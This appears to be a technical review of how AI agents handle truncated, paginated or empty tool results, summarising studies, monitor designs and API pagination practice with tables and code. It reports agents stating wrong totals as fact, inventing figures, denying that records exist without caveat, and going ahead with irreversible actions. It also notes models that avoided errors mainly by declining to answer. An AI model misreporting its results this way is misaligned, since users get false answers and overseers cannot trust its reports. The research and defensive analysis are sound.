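Truncated logs can also undermine experiments on output limits. *Harness or Model?* (2026) reports a comparison of a 100,000-byte limit with a 30,000-byte one on 12 coding tasks, using two configurations and one run of each. The researchers first concluded that truncation did not explain the cost differences between harnesses, but the paper withdraws that conclusion. For one configuration, the data were compatible with anything from a 20% saving to a 53% increase. The logs had also kept only the first 2,000 characters of each tool result, so it was impossible to tell whether any result had reached the 30,000-byte limit.

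## What agents do with plausible partial data

The agent that reported revenue of 32,000 when the true figure was 48,750 had correctly added up the half of the rows it received. Anyone who didn't already know the revenue would have had no reason to doubt the reported figure.

Kaynar and colleagues took this example from RetryRealistic, a test environment they built to see what agents do when tools fail. The agents work with real files and file permissions, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The shortest solution to each of the 30 tasks takes two to seven tool calls. Each task has a known answer and a second way to reach it if one tool fails.

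In each faulted run, the environment interferes with one tool call, such as the query that retrieves the sales table. Some of the nine fault types are temporary. A timeout, for example, has a 50% chance of clearing when the agent repeats the call. The partial-data fault is permanent, so the same call returns a degraded result every time, with no error message.

Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each did 525 runs with a fault, 2,100 in total. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known one and classified it as correct, as an honest failure (the agent reported that the data was unavailable, or gave no result) or as a fabrication (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact). The 32,000 counts as a fabrication even though the agent invented nothing, because the answer was wrong and the agent expressed no doubt about it. The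 grades seem reliable, since two other models graded a sample of 216 runs and agreed with each other on 94% of them.

### Wrong answers by type of fault

| Fault | Wrong, stated as fact | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
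| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command ended with an error code | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data led to more than twice as many wrong answers as any other fault, and it was the worst fault for all four models. It accounted for about 15% of the runs but a third of the wrong answers.

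The problem is clearest in DeepSeek-V4, the most accurate model. It stated a wrong answer in only 5.5% of its faulted runs, against 19–26% for the other three models, but its rate with partial data was 27.2%. Partial data accounted for 22 of its roughly 29 wrong answers.

The 38.3% may understate the risk. It covers 324 runs, but in 17 of them the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In another 84 the fault changed nothing, for instance because the call returned a single row, so there was nothing to cut. The agent received degraded data in the other 223. If all the wrong answers came from these runs, the agent answered wrongly in about 56% of them.

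For responses from the web server, however, the fault apparently rescales numbers instead of removing records, so some of the wrong answers may have come from altered values. Kaynar and colleagues don't report these separately from wrong answers caused by missing records.

They conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type explained only 6.1% of the variation in wrong answers, though, compared with 3.8% for the model. Most of the variation came from something else, perhaps the task or chance.

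### The same tasks with different payloads

The faults in the table aren't directly comparable, because some apply only to certain tasks and some are easier to recover from than others. Permission denial was particularly hard to get around, partly because the environment stopped agents from changing the permissions themselves, and only 6.6% of answers were correct. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%.

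A second experiment therefore kept everything the same except the payload. On 27 tasks, the same tool call returned partial data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data was unavailable:

| Payload | Wrong, stated as fact | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| Empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| Denial | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

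Compared with a denial, partial data lowered the share of correct answers by about 19 percentage points and raised the share of wrong ones by the same amount. The share of honest failures hardly changed between the three payloads. This is the best evidence in the study that partial data itself causes wrong answers. A likely explanation is that an agent that meets a denial looks for the second route to the answer, while an agent with half a table already has numbers to add up.

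The effect varied widely by model. DeepSeek-V4 gave wrong answers in 25% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in none when the tool explicitly refused. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, the rates were 37% and 33%.

For an agent to mistake a truncated result for a complete one, the remaining data also has to look like an answer. In Sethi and colleagues' benchmark, where truncation removed the value the user had requested, only 3.5% of responses were dishonest.

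### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying behavior "silent ingestion". The agent accepts faulty data as valid when the data first arrives, doesn't retry the call or mention a problem, and bases its answer on that data.

The results don't support another plausible explanation, that agents retry a failing call until they run out of steps and then make something up. With permanent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times gave wrong answers in 7.0% of runs, against 20.7% for agents that retried once or not at all.

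This doesn't show that retrying protects an agent. A call that returns partial data never visibly fails, so all the partial-data runs fall into the group with few retries and raise that group's wrong-answer rate. When the tool denied access outright, the rate of wrong answers stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

For partial and malformed data, Kaynar and colleagues instead counted how often the agent repeated the affected call. The agent repeated it at most once in 554 of 609 runs (91%), and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in a wrong answer.

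The 91% is weaker evidence of silent ingestion than it seems. An agent that noticed the missing rows and turned to another source would also count as not repeating the call. Switching sources would have been the better choice, because repeating the call returned the same faulty data. The 609 runs also include the 84 in which the fault changed nothing, so there was no problem to notice. The figure does show that agents rarely fetch the same data again to check it.

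### Reasoning and instructions

The reasoning that agents normally write before each action seems to give them a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete. When Kaynar and colleagues removed it, the rate of wrong answers rose from 38% to 52% with partial data and from 17.3% to 25.6% across all faults. The share of correct answers across all faults stayed the same, so the extra wrong answers replaced honest failures. Even with written reasoning, more than a third of the partial-data runs ended in a wrong answer.

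*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) complicates this finding. Kraishan ran six models on 24 tasks, with one fault in some trials and none in others. Three of the four types of fault produced an error message. The fourth silently altered the result but kept its format, by changing a number, replacing a field or dropping one item from a list. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a silent change. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked properly, so some of the 58.8% may not reflect real detection. Kraishan gives no separate rate for shortened lists, which may be harder to notice than an implausible number.

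The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family. On average, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often. This seems to contradict the RetryRealistic result, but Kaynar and colleagues removed reasoning from the same agents, whereas Kraishan compared models with different training and included faults with error messages. Kraishan also judged detection from what the agent wrote next, so an agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it counted as having missed it. Together, the studies suggest that written reasoning can help an agent catch incomplete data, but that choosing a reasoning model doesn't guarantee that it will.

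Instructions had little effect on silent faults. Kaynar and colleagues added a short clause requiring agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value they had not obtained from a tool. The rate of wrong answers after a permission denial fell from 15% to 6%, but with partial data it went from 38% to 40%. The agent that reported 32,000 would have had no sign that it was breaking this rule, since every number in its sum came from a tool.

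Kraishan tried a more relevant instruction, asking two models to check briefly after each call whether the result was what they expected. Detection of silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan tested only this one sentence on these two models, so a more specific instruction, such as one to compare the number of rows with a known total, might still work.

### Why checking the answer against the data misses truncation

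Kaynar and colleagues also had a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supervise the agent. An early version of this Monitor judged whether an answer was fabricated. It rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones, so they replaced most of that judgment with code.

The final version works in two stages. Once an error appears, the Monitor reviews each step and can send the agent a correction. When the agent submits its answer, code recalculates any sum, average or count from the rows the agent retrieved, and checks whether the main values in the answer appear in a tool result. The Monitor then checks only whether the answer addresses the question asked. If an answer fails a check, the agent can revise it once.

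Across all faults, the Monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the share of wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. With partial data, it cut wrong answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and a version that used only the code checks on the final answer didn't reduce them (40.7%).

One reason is that truncated data contains no error to set off the Monitor, which never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. The other is that any check that recomputes an answer from the same partial data will repeat the mistake. If an agent has only the newest 100 of the company's 1,240 invoices and reports that customers owe $96,000, code that adds up those invoices will get the same total and approve the answer, although customers actually owe $520,000.

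The code compares the agent's answer with Q(R), the answer from the returned rows, but the user needs Q(S), the answer from the whole source. The check catches arithmetic mistakes but misses truncation, because the agent's answer can match Q(R) even when Q(R) differs from Q(S). A more careful reviewer with the same rows would have the same problem.

Information about whether a result is complete has to come from outside the returned rows. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) proposes that tools record this, so that later checks do not treat a partial page as the whole table. If a tool keeps no such record, the harness can send more queries to check.

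*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested this second approach. Agents had to count how many of 400 catalog records met two or three conditions, using an API that returned only the count. Under one of the study's six faults, the API never reported a count above five.

Their check relies on the fact that the records that meet a condition and the records that don't must add up to all the records:

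N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Here N is the count that the API returns. For the company's invoices, 310 unpaid and 930 paid make 1,240. If the API caps every count at five, the equation becomes 5 + 5 = 5, so at least one of the counts must be wrong. Each count looks possible by itself, so an agent can detect the cap only by comparing them.

Dip and colleagues gave a judge model the agent's request and the API's response, with or without the results of these extra queries. The judge either advised the agent or had the harness block suspect counts. With the capped total, seven open-weight models gave wrong answers at these rates:

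| Judge | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 92.9% |
| Without the extra queries, blocking | 86.7% |
| With the extra queries, advising | 91.7% |
| With the extra queries, blocking | 5.6% |

A judge that had only the request and the response was almost useless, even when it could block an answer. The extra queries provided the evidence, but the agents mostly reported the capped count anyway unless the harness stopped them. Blocking also rarely led to the right answer, and across all six faults, about 90% of runs with the blocking judge ended without a count.

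For lists, the harness can test whether each returned record meets the conditions. This catches records that don't belong, but as Dip and colleagues point out, it can't detect records that the API never returned.

### Results for newer models

None of the four models in RetryRealistic was among the strongest of late 2026. Dip and colleagues also tested three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on their counting tasks. Without checks, GPT-5.6 Luna gave a wrong count in 59.0% of faulted runs, GPT-5.6 Terra in 62.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 89.4%. The seven open-weight models averaged 74.0%.

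These rates combine all six faults, most of which involve misapplied filters, so they don't measure how the GPT-5.6 models handle missing data in particular. The agents also had less information than in RetryRealistic, because they received only a count and had no rows to inspect.

When Dip and colleagues told the GPT-5.6 models to run the counting check themselves, the rate of wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but the share of correct answers on tasks with no fault also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%. The models apparently avoided mistakes mainly by declining to answer.

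In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested still newer models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra) in tests separate from their retail experiment. A user asked for an irreversible action, such as canceling a flight reservation, and the search returned only the first of two matching records. The models went ahead in 93–100% of runs, about as often as when only one record existed (96–100%).

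All three models investigated when the result showed that something was missing. When the search returned one record but reported two matches, they opened the second record every time and never acted without asking the user.

It is also debatable whether going ahead without such a sign is a mistake by the model. The search tool had the same description as one that returns every match, so a model that trusted the description would conclude that only one record existed. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every query available to an agent returns the same results in two situations, the agent is equally likely to act in both before asking the user anything. A more cautious agent would ask more often in both, including when only one record exists and the question is unnecessary.

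The agents in RetryRealistic had a better chance because each task offered a second route to the answer, so an agent that suspected a problem with the sales table could have looked elsewhere. The results for Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models don't establish whether those models would look elsewhere when the first result looked complete.

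## Pages, cursors and default row limits

GitHub's API returns long lists in pages, and the caller has to request each further page. GitHub's *About pagination* gives the example of a public repository with more than 1,600 open issues, where a request for the issues returns only 30. The agent can retrieve the rest with more calls, whereas a harness that truncates a result can put records out of its reach. But the agent has to notice that there are more pages and recognize the last one.

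### Offsets, page numbers and cursors

With offset pagination, the caller specifies how many records to skip and how many to return. To read the company's 1,240 invoices, an agent could request 100 records at offset 0, the next 100 at offset 100, and so on. The thirteenth request, at offset 1,200, returns the last 40. In SQL, the standard language for database queries, the second request looks like this:

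```sql
SELECT * FROM invoices ORDER BY issued DESC, id LIMIT 100 OFFSET 100;
```

Page-number pagination works the same way, except that the server calculates the offset. Page p of a list with s records per page starts at offset (p − 1) × s, so page 13 of the invoices starts at offset 1,200.

With cursor pagination, the server keeps track of the position. The agent sends its first request without a cursor, then copies the cursor from each response unchanged into the next request. The agent can't jump ahead to page 7, because only the server can produce the cursor for that page.

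The loops below read every page. `get` stands for a call to the API, and `rows` collects the records:

```python
# Offset: stop at an empty page
rows, offset = [], 0
while True:
    items = get(offset=offset, limit=100)["items"]
    if not items:
        break
    rows += items
    offset += len(items)

# Page number: stop when the server reports no next page
rows, number = [], 1
while True:
    page = get(page=number, per_page=100)
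    rows += page["items"]
    if not page["has_next"]:
        break
    number += 1

# Cursor: stop when the server returns no cursor
rows, cursor = [], None
while True:
    page = get(cursor=cursor)
    rows += page["items"]
    cursor = page.get("next_cursor")
    if cursor is None:
        break
```

None of these loops stops just because a page is shorter than expected. In the second, `has_next` stands for whatever signal the API provides, which for GitHub is a link labeled `next`. GitHub can also include a link to the last page, which gives a rough count. If the last page is number 13 and the page size is 100, the list has between 1,201 and 1,300 records.

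The cursor loop tests for a missing cursor because, in the Model Context Protocol's pagination rules, an empty string is a valid cursor that clients must not treat as the end of the results. Python treats an empty string as false, so a loop that tested `if not cursor` would stop too early if it received one.

### Default limits

If the caller doesn't specify a page size, the server uses its own default. Octokit's *plugin-paginate-rest.js*, the documentation of a software library for GitHub's API, gives the usual default there as 30 and the maximum as 100. The search engine Elasticsearch returns only the top ten documents, according to Elastic's *Search your data*. The other limits in this table come from Honeycomb's *Pagination*, ReadMe's *Limiting API Results* and SmartBear's API documentation, all from companies that sell tools to software developers:

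| System | Default page | Maximum | Sign that there are more records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 30 | 100 per page | Link in the HTTP header |
| Elasticsearch | 10 | 10,000 over all pages, by offset | Total in the response |
| Honeycomb | 20 | 100 per page | Link in the response body |
| ReadMe | 10 | 100 per page | Link in the HTTP header |
| SmartBear | 30 | 100 per page, less for some resources | Link in the HTTP header |

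An HTTP header is part of the envelope, so the model may never receive it. Coding agents often call APIs with `curl`, which prints only the response body unless the caller adds `--include`. Without that option, an agent that requested the repository's issues would see 30 of them and no link. Even an agent that reads the header can't be sure what a missing link means, because GitHub omits it both when all the results fit on one page and when that part of the API doesn't support pagination.

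Requesting a very large page doesn't solve the problem, because SmartBear never returns more than its maximum page size. An agent that requested 500 invoices and received 100 might conclude that there were only 100. If it continued but advanced its offset by 500, it would skip invoices 101 to 500. The offset loop above avoids this by advancing by the number of records received.

Many agent tools also discard the sign that more records exist. Zhao and colleagues surveyed the code of 418 lookup tools from MCP servers, agent toolkits and benchmarks. Among the servers and toolkits, 211 tools capped their results, and 85 of these (40%) gave no count, flag, cursor or notice that more records existed. In 73 of the 85, the underlying API provided such a sign and the tool dropped it. For example, one tool that lists a business's customers in the payment service Stripe drops the `has_more` flag that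 Stripe's API returns. The researchers chose the servers and toolkits by hand, so the 40% isn't an estimate for agent tools in general.

### When the stopping rule fails

Pages after an empty one can still contain results. Suppose the invoice API reads 100 invoices at a time and then removes those that don't match the query. The five unpaid invoices of Harbour Foods can be on at most five of the 13 pages, so at least eight pages will be empty, perhaps including the first. An agent that stopped at an empty page could report that Harbour Foods owes nothing. If the API uses cursors, an agent that follows them to the end will find all five invoices. The offset loop is safe only when the server filters the records before dividing them into pages, as the SQL query above would if it had a filter.

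Sometimes a server marks a page as the last when more records remain. *Device Sync API Bug*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes an API that lists the devices a company has recently added or removed. The API returned three records when no page limit was set. With a limit of one record per page, it returned one record and a flag that more would follow, but the next page was empty and flagged as the last. A program that followed the cursor correctly would have missed two of the three records.

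The post doesn't explain the bug, but the part of the cursor that the developer shows decodes to what looks like a timestamp, about 25 minutes after the latest of the three changes. The second request may therefore have covered only changes made after that time.

**Capped totals.** Comparing a reported total with the number of records collected may not reveal missing records if the total is capped. By default, Elasticsearch counts matches accurately only up to 10,000. Elastic's *The search API* explains that the response labels an exact total `eq` and a lower bound `gte` ("greater than or equal"). Elasticsearch also limits paging by offset to 10,000 records by default. An agent that paged as far as it could would therefore have 10,000 records and a reported total of 10,000, and its results would appear complete. The agent could easily overlook the label, or a wrapper might drop it. In Dip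 and colleagues' experiment, the API that capped every count at five had the same fault but provided no label.

**Shifting records.** An offset counts from the start of the list, so it can repeat or skip records if the list changes between requests. Suppose an agent has read the newest 100 invoices when a clerk enters another. Every invoice moves down one place, and the agent receives the hundredth again at the top of the second page. If the clerk instead deletes one of the first 100, the 101st invoice moves up to the first page, which the agent has already read, so the agent never sees it.

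Agents can cause this problem themselves. Suppose that one has to change the status of all 310 unpaid invoices to "reminder sent". It requests the unpaid invoices 100 at a time and updates each page before requesting the next:

| Request | Invoices still unpaid | Invoices received |
|---|---|---|
| Offset 0 | 310 | 100 |
| Offset 100 | 210 | 100 |
| Offset 200 | 110 | 0 |

The agent stops at the empty page, leaving 110 invoices unchanged. It should either collect all 310 before changing any, or keep requesting offset 0 until no invoices come back.

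Honeycomb recommends cursors for large or frequently changing data, because a cursor tracks the caller's exact position. This is true of a cursor that records, say, the date and number of the last invoice sent, but some cursors contain only an offset or page number, which offers no protection when records shift. In an example from Model Context Protocol's toolkit for the Ruby programming language, the cursor after a page of 50 tools is "50". dbmcp_server's *pagination.rs*, part of a program that connects agents to databases, encodes the offset so that it looks like random text. The cursor in the Harbour Foods example, `eyJwYWdlIjogMn0=`, is `{"page": 2}` in a common encoding called Base64.

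**Expired cursors.** Honeycomb warns that a cursor may not work in a later session. This could affect an agent that waits overnight for a user's approval before continuing. The server should return an error for an expired cursor. If it ignored the cursor and returned the first page, the agent might count the first 100 invoices twice or go through the whole list again. The agent could catch this by checking each page for record numbers it has already seen. This check would also catch the duplicates that appear when someone adds a record, but not records the agent skipped.

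**Forgotten limits.** The limit may also be in a query that the agent wrote itself. An agent exploring the database might run this query to see what the records look like:

```sql
SELECT id, amount FROM invoices WHERE status = 'open' LIMIT 100;
```

If the agent later adds up the amounts, the total will cover only 100 of the 310 unpaid invoices. No program will add a notice that rows are missing, because the database returned exactly what the query requested. By then, the harness may also have replaced the query with a summary that omits the limit.

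A row limit can make a total wrong if it applies before the rows are added up. `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM invoices WHERE status = 'open' LIMIT 100` gives the correct total because the database adds all 310 amounts first and then limits the output, which is a single row. When a result has exactly as many rows as the limit, an agent should suspect that rows are missing and can check by requesting one extra row. If a query with `LIMIT 101` returns 101 rows, there are more than 100.

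### What MCP leaves to tool authors

As of its November 2025 revision, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has pagination rules for a server's own lists, such as its list of tools, but not for the data that the tools return. The server chooses the page size, and the client, which is part of the harness, should keep requesting pages until a response has no cursor.

If the client stops before the last page, the model doesn't receive the full list of tools. *MCP: Cursor only registers the first page*, a 2026 bug report, describes this failure in the code editor Cursor (unrelated to the pagination token). A server offered 14 tools in pages of eight, and the editor gave its agent only the first eight. A Cursor employee reproduced the bug and confirmed that the editor never requests the second page. An agent could then tell the user that it has no tool for a task when the server offers one.

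The specification has no field for marking tool results as partial. Tool developers who want to paginate results have to choose the page size, explain the paging in the tool's description, keep the records in a stable order, decide how long a cursor stays valid and indicate when there are more results. *Stratum* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, indicates this by returning the page number, the number of pages and a `has_more` flag with every response.

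The Model Context Protocol specification offers some advice on "handles" that also applies to cursors. A handle is a string that a tool returns and accepts again in later calls, such as the ID of a shopping basket. The specification recommends stating in the tool's description how long a handle lasts, so that the model has this information in advance. A call with an expired handle should return an error that explains the problem.

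The type of error can also affect whether the model sees that a cursor was invalid. When a client sends an invalid cursor while listing tools, the server should return error code −32602, which the client can handle. dbmcp_server uses the same code for invalid cursors in tool calls, which is risky because the model may never see that error. It is more likely to see a result with `isError` set to true.

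### Do agents request the next page?

The coding-agent software in Petrova and colleagues' logs also shortens long results. In 2,607 sessions, no agent used a cursor to request the next part of a shortened result, even though long results were common.

The zero doesn't prove that the agents ignored the missing data, because Petrova and colleagues counted only requests with an explicit cursor. An agent that responded to a long list with a narrower search, which is often the better choice, would not appear in the count. The statistics they had from two other teams' logs didn't include pagination, so nobody has confirmed the zero outside this one piece of software.

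The paper also doesn't give the number of shortened results. If there were 3,000, finding no cursor requests would mean the true rate of such requests is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If there were only 30, the rate could be as high as 10%.

Since agents read only the first part of a result, Petrova and colleagues asked what that part should contain. In their file-finding test, moving the right file to the top of the list hardly changed the models' accuracy. They conclude that accuracy depends on whether the first part includes the file, not on where the file appears in it. The test measured the effect of position directly, but the prompt told the models to ignore the order, which may have reduced that effect. Inclusion was bound to matter in this test, because the models had to choose from the list and couldn't choose a file that wasn't on it.

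Requesting more pages would often not have helped. The file search missed the right file in 221 of the 500 tasks, but it reached its cap of 50 files in only 136 tasks, so at least 85 of the failures had no second page to request. In one failure, the path of the right file shared no words with the problem description.

Zhao and colleagues found that agents sometimes fetch the missing results. In one version of their test, the search returned one of two matching records, with the fields `total_matches: 2` and `has_more: true`. The agent could get the other by repeating the search with an offset of 1. The 36 earlier models fetched it in 855 of 2,880 runs (30%). They went ahead with the irreversible action in 8% of those runs, compared with 74% of the runs in which they hadn't fetched it. Some of this difference may be because the models that chose to look were more cautious.

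Among the earlier models, Llama 4 Maverick never fetched the second record, DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 91% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash always did. Most models could state the number of matches when asked, so missing the count doesn't explain why they went ahead. Reasoning helped at least one of them. When Zhao and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, it fetched the second record in over 90% of runs, up from under 10%.

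Zhao and colleagues told the models to ask the user if a description matched more than one record. With this instruction, the earlier models acted in 9% of runs instead of 54%, but they fetched the second record only slightly more often (in 921 runs instead of 855).

Claude Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models always fetched the second record, so the zero in Petrova and colleagues' logs doesn't apply to them. But fetching one extra record is easy, and the experiment doesn't show whether these models would read twelve more pages of invoices.

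Agents can also do worse by trying to read every result. In 2024, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues compared search tools for SWE-agent, an early coding agent. One tool made the agent request matches one at a time. Another summarized the matches up to a cap and suggested a narrower search if there were too many. The agent solved fewer tasks with the first tool because it tended to step through every match and use up its budget. The experiment used much older models and showed only one match per page, so it is stronger evidence against tiny pages than against pagination. It also suggests that whether an agent keeps paging depends on how the tool presents the next step.

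### Paging by writing code

An agent that can run code doesn't need a separate tool call for each page. It can write one of the loops above and print only the answer, so the 1,240 invoices never enter its context window. GitHub's JavaScript library has a function, `octokit.paginate()`, that requests every page and returns all the records as one list. For the repository with more than 1,600 open issues, it would replace at least 17 tool calls, even at 100 issues per page.

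Code that follows pagination links can also lose information. GitHub's documentation includes a sample script for programmers whose library has no pagination function. The script follows the links correctly but deletes the fields `total_count` and `incomplete_results` from each response before collecting the records. An agent that copied it would lose a total it could have checked its list against and any warning that the search was incomplete. According to Octokit, its pagination function supports only the parts of the API that return lists, and elsewhere it behaves like a single ordinary request.

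Benchmarks rarely measure whether agents read every page. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tested 24 models in 54,000 runs, attributes 49% of failures to "incomplete aggregation", meaning the agent didn't produce a value or piece of evidence the task required. A missed page could cause such a failure, but so could a skipped step or an overly strict grader, and the benchmark doesn't separate these causes.

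In *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), agents write Bash or Python code to use copies of the Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar APIs. Its 224 tasks are a more natural setting for paging by code than those of Dip and colleagues, whose agents could run only one `curl` command per turn. The score depends on how the agent changed the database, not on which calls it made. An agent that left a file undeleted because it missed a page would fail the task, but the score wouldn't show why. To identify missed pages, a benchmark would have to track which of the necessary records reached the agent, as Zhao and colleagues did with their second record.

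## What an empty result can mean

An agent that has read every page of a result may still have no records. The search for Harbour Foods' unpaid invoices could come back empty for at least six reasons:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| No match | Harbour Foods has paid all its invoices. |
| Unknown term | The agent asks for "unpaid" invoices, but the database calls them "open". |
| Wrong format, spelling or scope | The agent types "Harbor Foods" or searches the wrong year. |
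| No permission | The agent's account covers the London office, but the Leeds office sent the invoices. |
| Not indexed | A clerk scanned the invoices, but nobody added them to the search index. |
| Hidden error | The database timed out, and the wrapper returned an empty list. |

The top row is the only one in which Harbour Foods owes nothing, and the remedies for the other five differ. Repeating the call may work after a timeout, and rewording the query may fix a wrong term, but neither will return invoices that the agent's account can't access.

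An empty result can mean that the search used the wrong term. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on questions about real, anonymized patients. One agent had to find a patient's first respiratory rate below 23 of the day. It searched using the respiratory rate code from LOINC, an international standard for naming medical measurements, but the hospital's data used a different code. The search matched nothing, and the agent concluded, "No such observation was found today." The record contained a rate of 21, measured at 2 a.m.

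Another agent had to count how often a patient had ostomy output. It searched the patient's procedures, found none that matched, and answered 0. But the hospital stores these measurements as observations, and the correct answer was 68. *ART* (2026) found a similar error in a different medical benchmark, where agents reported "no recent potassium level found" although the records contained valid values.

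Sometimes a search comes back empty because the agent added an unnecessary word. In Singh and colleagues' audit, an agent searched a register of clinical trials for "FDAAA 801 violations", meaning breaches of a US law on reporting trial results. It found nothing because the correct search term was "FDAAA 801". The wrapper for the same register also returned a success status with an empty list of outcomes when a trial had posted no results. The register's website labels such trials "No Results Posted", but the wrapper left out this label, so the agent couldn't tell a trial without results from a failed lookup.

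A tool may return an empty result because it filters out records the user isn't allowed to see. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system in which a manager of Store A who searches for support tickets receives only Store A's tickets, although the tool can search all of them. If the manager's agent looked for a Store B ticket, it would presumably find nothing. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) gives three options for a request that includes data the user isn't allowed to see: reject it, return the permitted part with an explanation, or ask the user to narrow it. Without the explanation, the omission would be a silent failure, but the explanation may reveal that the hidden records exist.

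### How live APIs handle unfamiliar terms

Li and colleagues began their study with a directory that matched 28,417 people for the job title "vp" and none for "vice_president", with a success status both times. The API's schema, a machine-readable description of the parameters it accepts, defined the job title only as text, so "vice_president" would pass any automatic check against the schema.

A schema can list a parameter's accepted values so that software can reject all others, but many schemas don't. Li's team examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions and found that 7.5% of the parameters had such a list and 15.2% had any constraint that a program could check. About 40% of the descriptions stated at least one constraint only in prose, which a person or language model might notice but a program could not enforce.

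To see how APIs respond to a wrong value, the researchers made three kinds of call for each parameter they tested:

1. A call without the parameter.
2. The same call with a valid value.
3. The same call with an altered value, such as a synonym.

They then compared the number of results and the first five records. In the directory, a search for vice presidents without a company-size filter found 160,884 people, and one with a valid size range found 28,417. An altered range could have had any of these outcomes:

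| Result with the altered range | What the server did |
|---|---|
| An error | Rejected it |
| The same 28,417 people | Read it correctly |
| The same 160,884 people | Ignored the filter |
| Nobody | Misread it, so that nothing matched |
| Something else | Misread it as a different range |

The range with a hyphen in place of the comma had the third outcome.

The researchers made the call without the parameter twice, because live data can change between calls. One count, for example, fell from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042. They excluded 42 of the 135 parameters they probed because even a valid value didn't change the result. Some of these may be filters that the server always ignores, so the study may underestimate silent failures.

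The altered values imitated mistakes that a language model might plausibly make. They included "uk" for "gb", "latest" for "newest", changes of capitalization and misspelled parameter names. The final data covered 219 altered calls to 27 vendors. Leaving out the calls that the server read correctly, the results were:

| Where the constraint appears | Silent failures | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Only in prose | 44 (72%) | 61 |
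| In machine-readable form | 0 | 111 |

Li and colleagues reached all the vendors through a service called Monid, which checks each request against the schema before passing it on. Monid raised 110 of the 111 errors in the bottom row, so those requests never reached a vendor. The zero therefore shows that a validator catches mistakes when the schema gives it something to check, not that vendors handle machine-readable constraints more carefully. An agent that calls a vendor directly might not have the same protection.

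The validator's errors were also more useful than the vendors'. Each one named the invalid parameter and listed its allowed values, so an agent could correct the call, while all 14 vendor errors contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

### Twelve models and a missing list of terms

Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary requests, such as finding engineers at US companies, and ran the resulting calls against live APIs. One filter, for a person's department, was described as "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." The vendor also accepted "hr", "it" and "marketing", among others, but "human_resources", "finance" and "engineering" returned nothing. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term that silently failed.

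The models did much better with two other filters from the same vendor that listed all the accepted terms in prose in their descriptions, failing in only 9 of 178 attempts. With the full list, the models could translate the user's words into the vendor's. For example, when a user asked for people with "verified" email addresses, they chose the vendor's term, "valid", all 23 times.

The researchers then listed the accepted department terms in the schema, and silent failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. The models may still have found the wrong people in some cases. The accepted terms that the researchers recovered include no obvious one for engineers, so a model may have chosen an accepted term that only roughly fitted the request.

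In a further experiment, the models received the real responses, could make more calls, and then wrote an answer for the user. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with zero rows because the model had used a term the vendor didn't accept. The questions included how many people work in engineering roles at US companies, and the true answers were in the millions. A separate model classified the replies:

- In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent asserted that no such people existed. It did so without any caveat in 28%.
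- In 12%, it invented a figure, such as "About 120,000 people work in human resources at US companies."

Most replies included some caveat, which is better than a flat denial but leaves the user to work out what went wrong. One reply included the correct suggestion that "the department filter value might need to be different" but still gave 0 as the answer.

Only 11 of the 94 runs included a retry with a different value, and none of these found the right records. Models looking for information security staff tried "information security", "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec". The vendor files these people under a broader department, "it", so no synonym for "information security" would find them.

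One model tried "engineering" twice as the department filter, then removed the filter. The API returned 42,619,384 records covering every department, which didn't answer the question about engineers but did show that the directory wasn't empty. The model then went back to guessing, this time with "technology".

Li and colleagues recommend repeating an empty query without its filter as a cheap way to tell a misread query from a true absence. It is less conclusive than that. If the unfiltered query finds records, the filter must have removed them all, but a correct filter that nobody matches would do the same. The three-call test avoids this problem by including a value known to be valid, which is exactly what the agent lacks. Reading the department names in a few of the unfiltered records would be more informative, if the API includes them. (How much an empty result should change an agent's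 beliefs is a question of probability, which the next section takes up.)

### How widely these results apply

When Li and colleagues repeated the agent experiment with two more vendors, 355 tool calls produced no silent empty results. Undocumented values are a problem mainly when the model can't guess them. One of these vendors didn't document the values for its language filter, but the models correctly guessed standard codes such as "en" and "fr".

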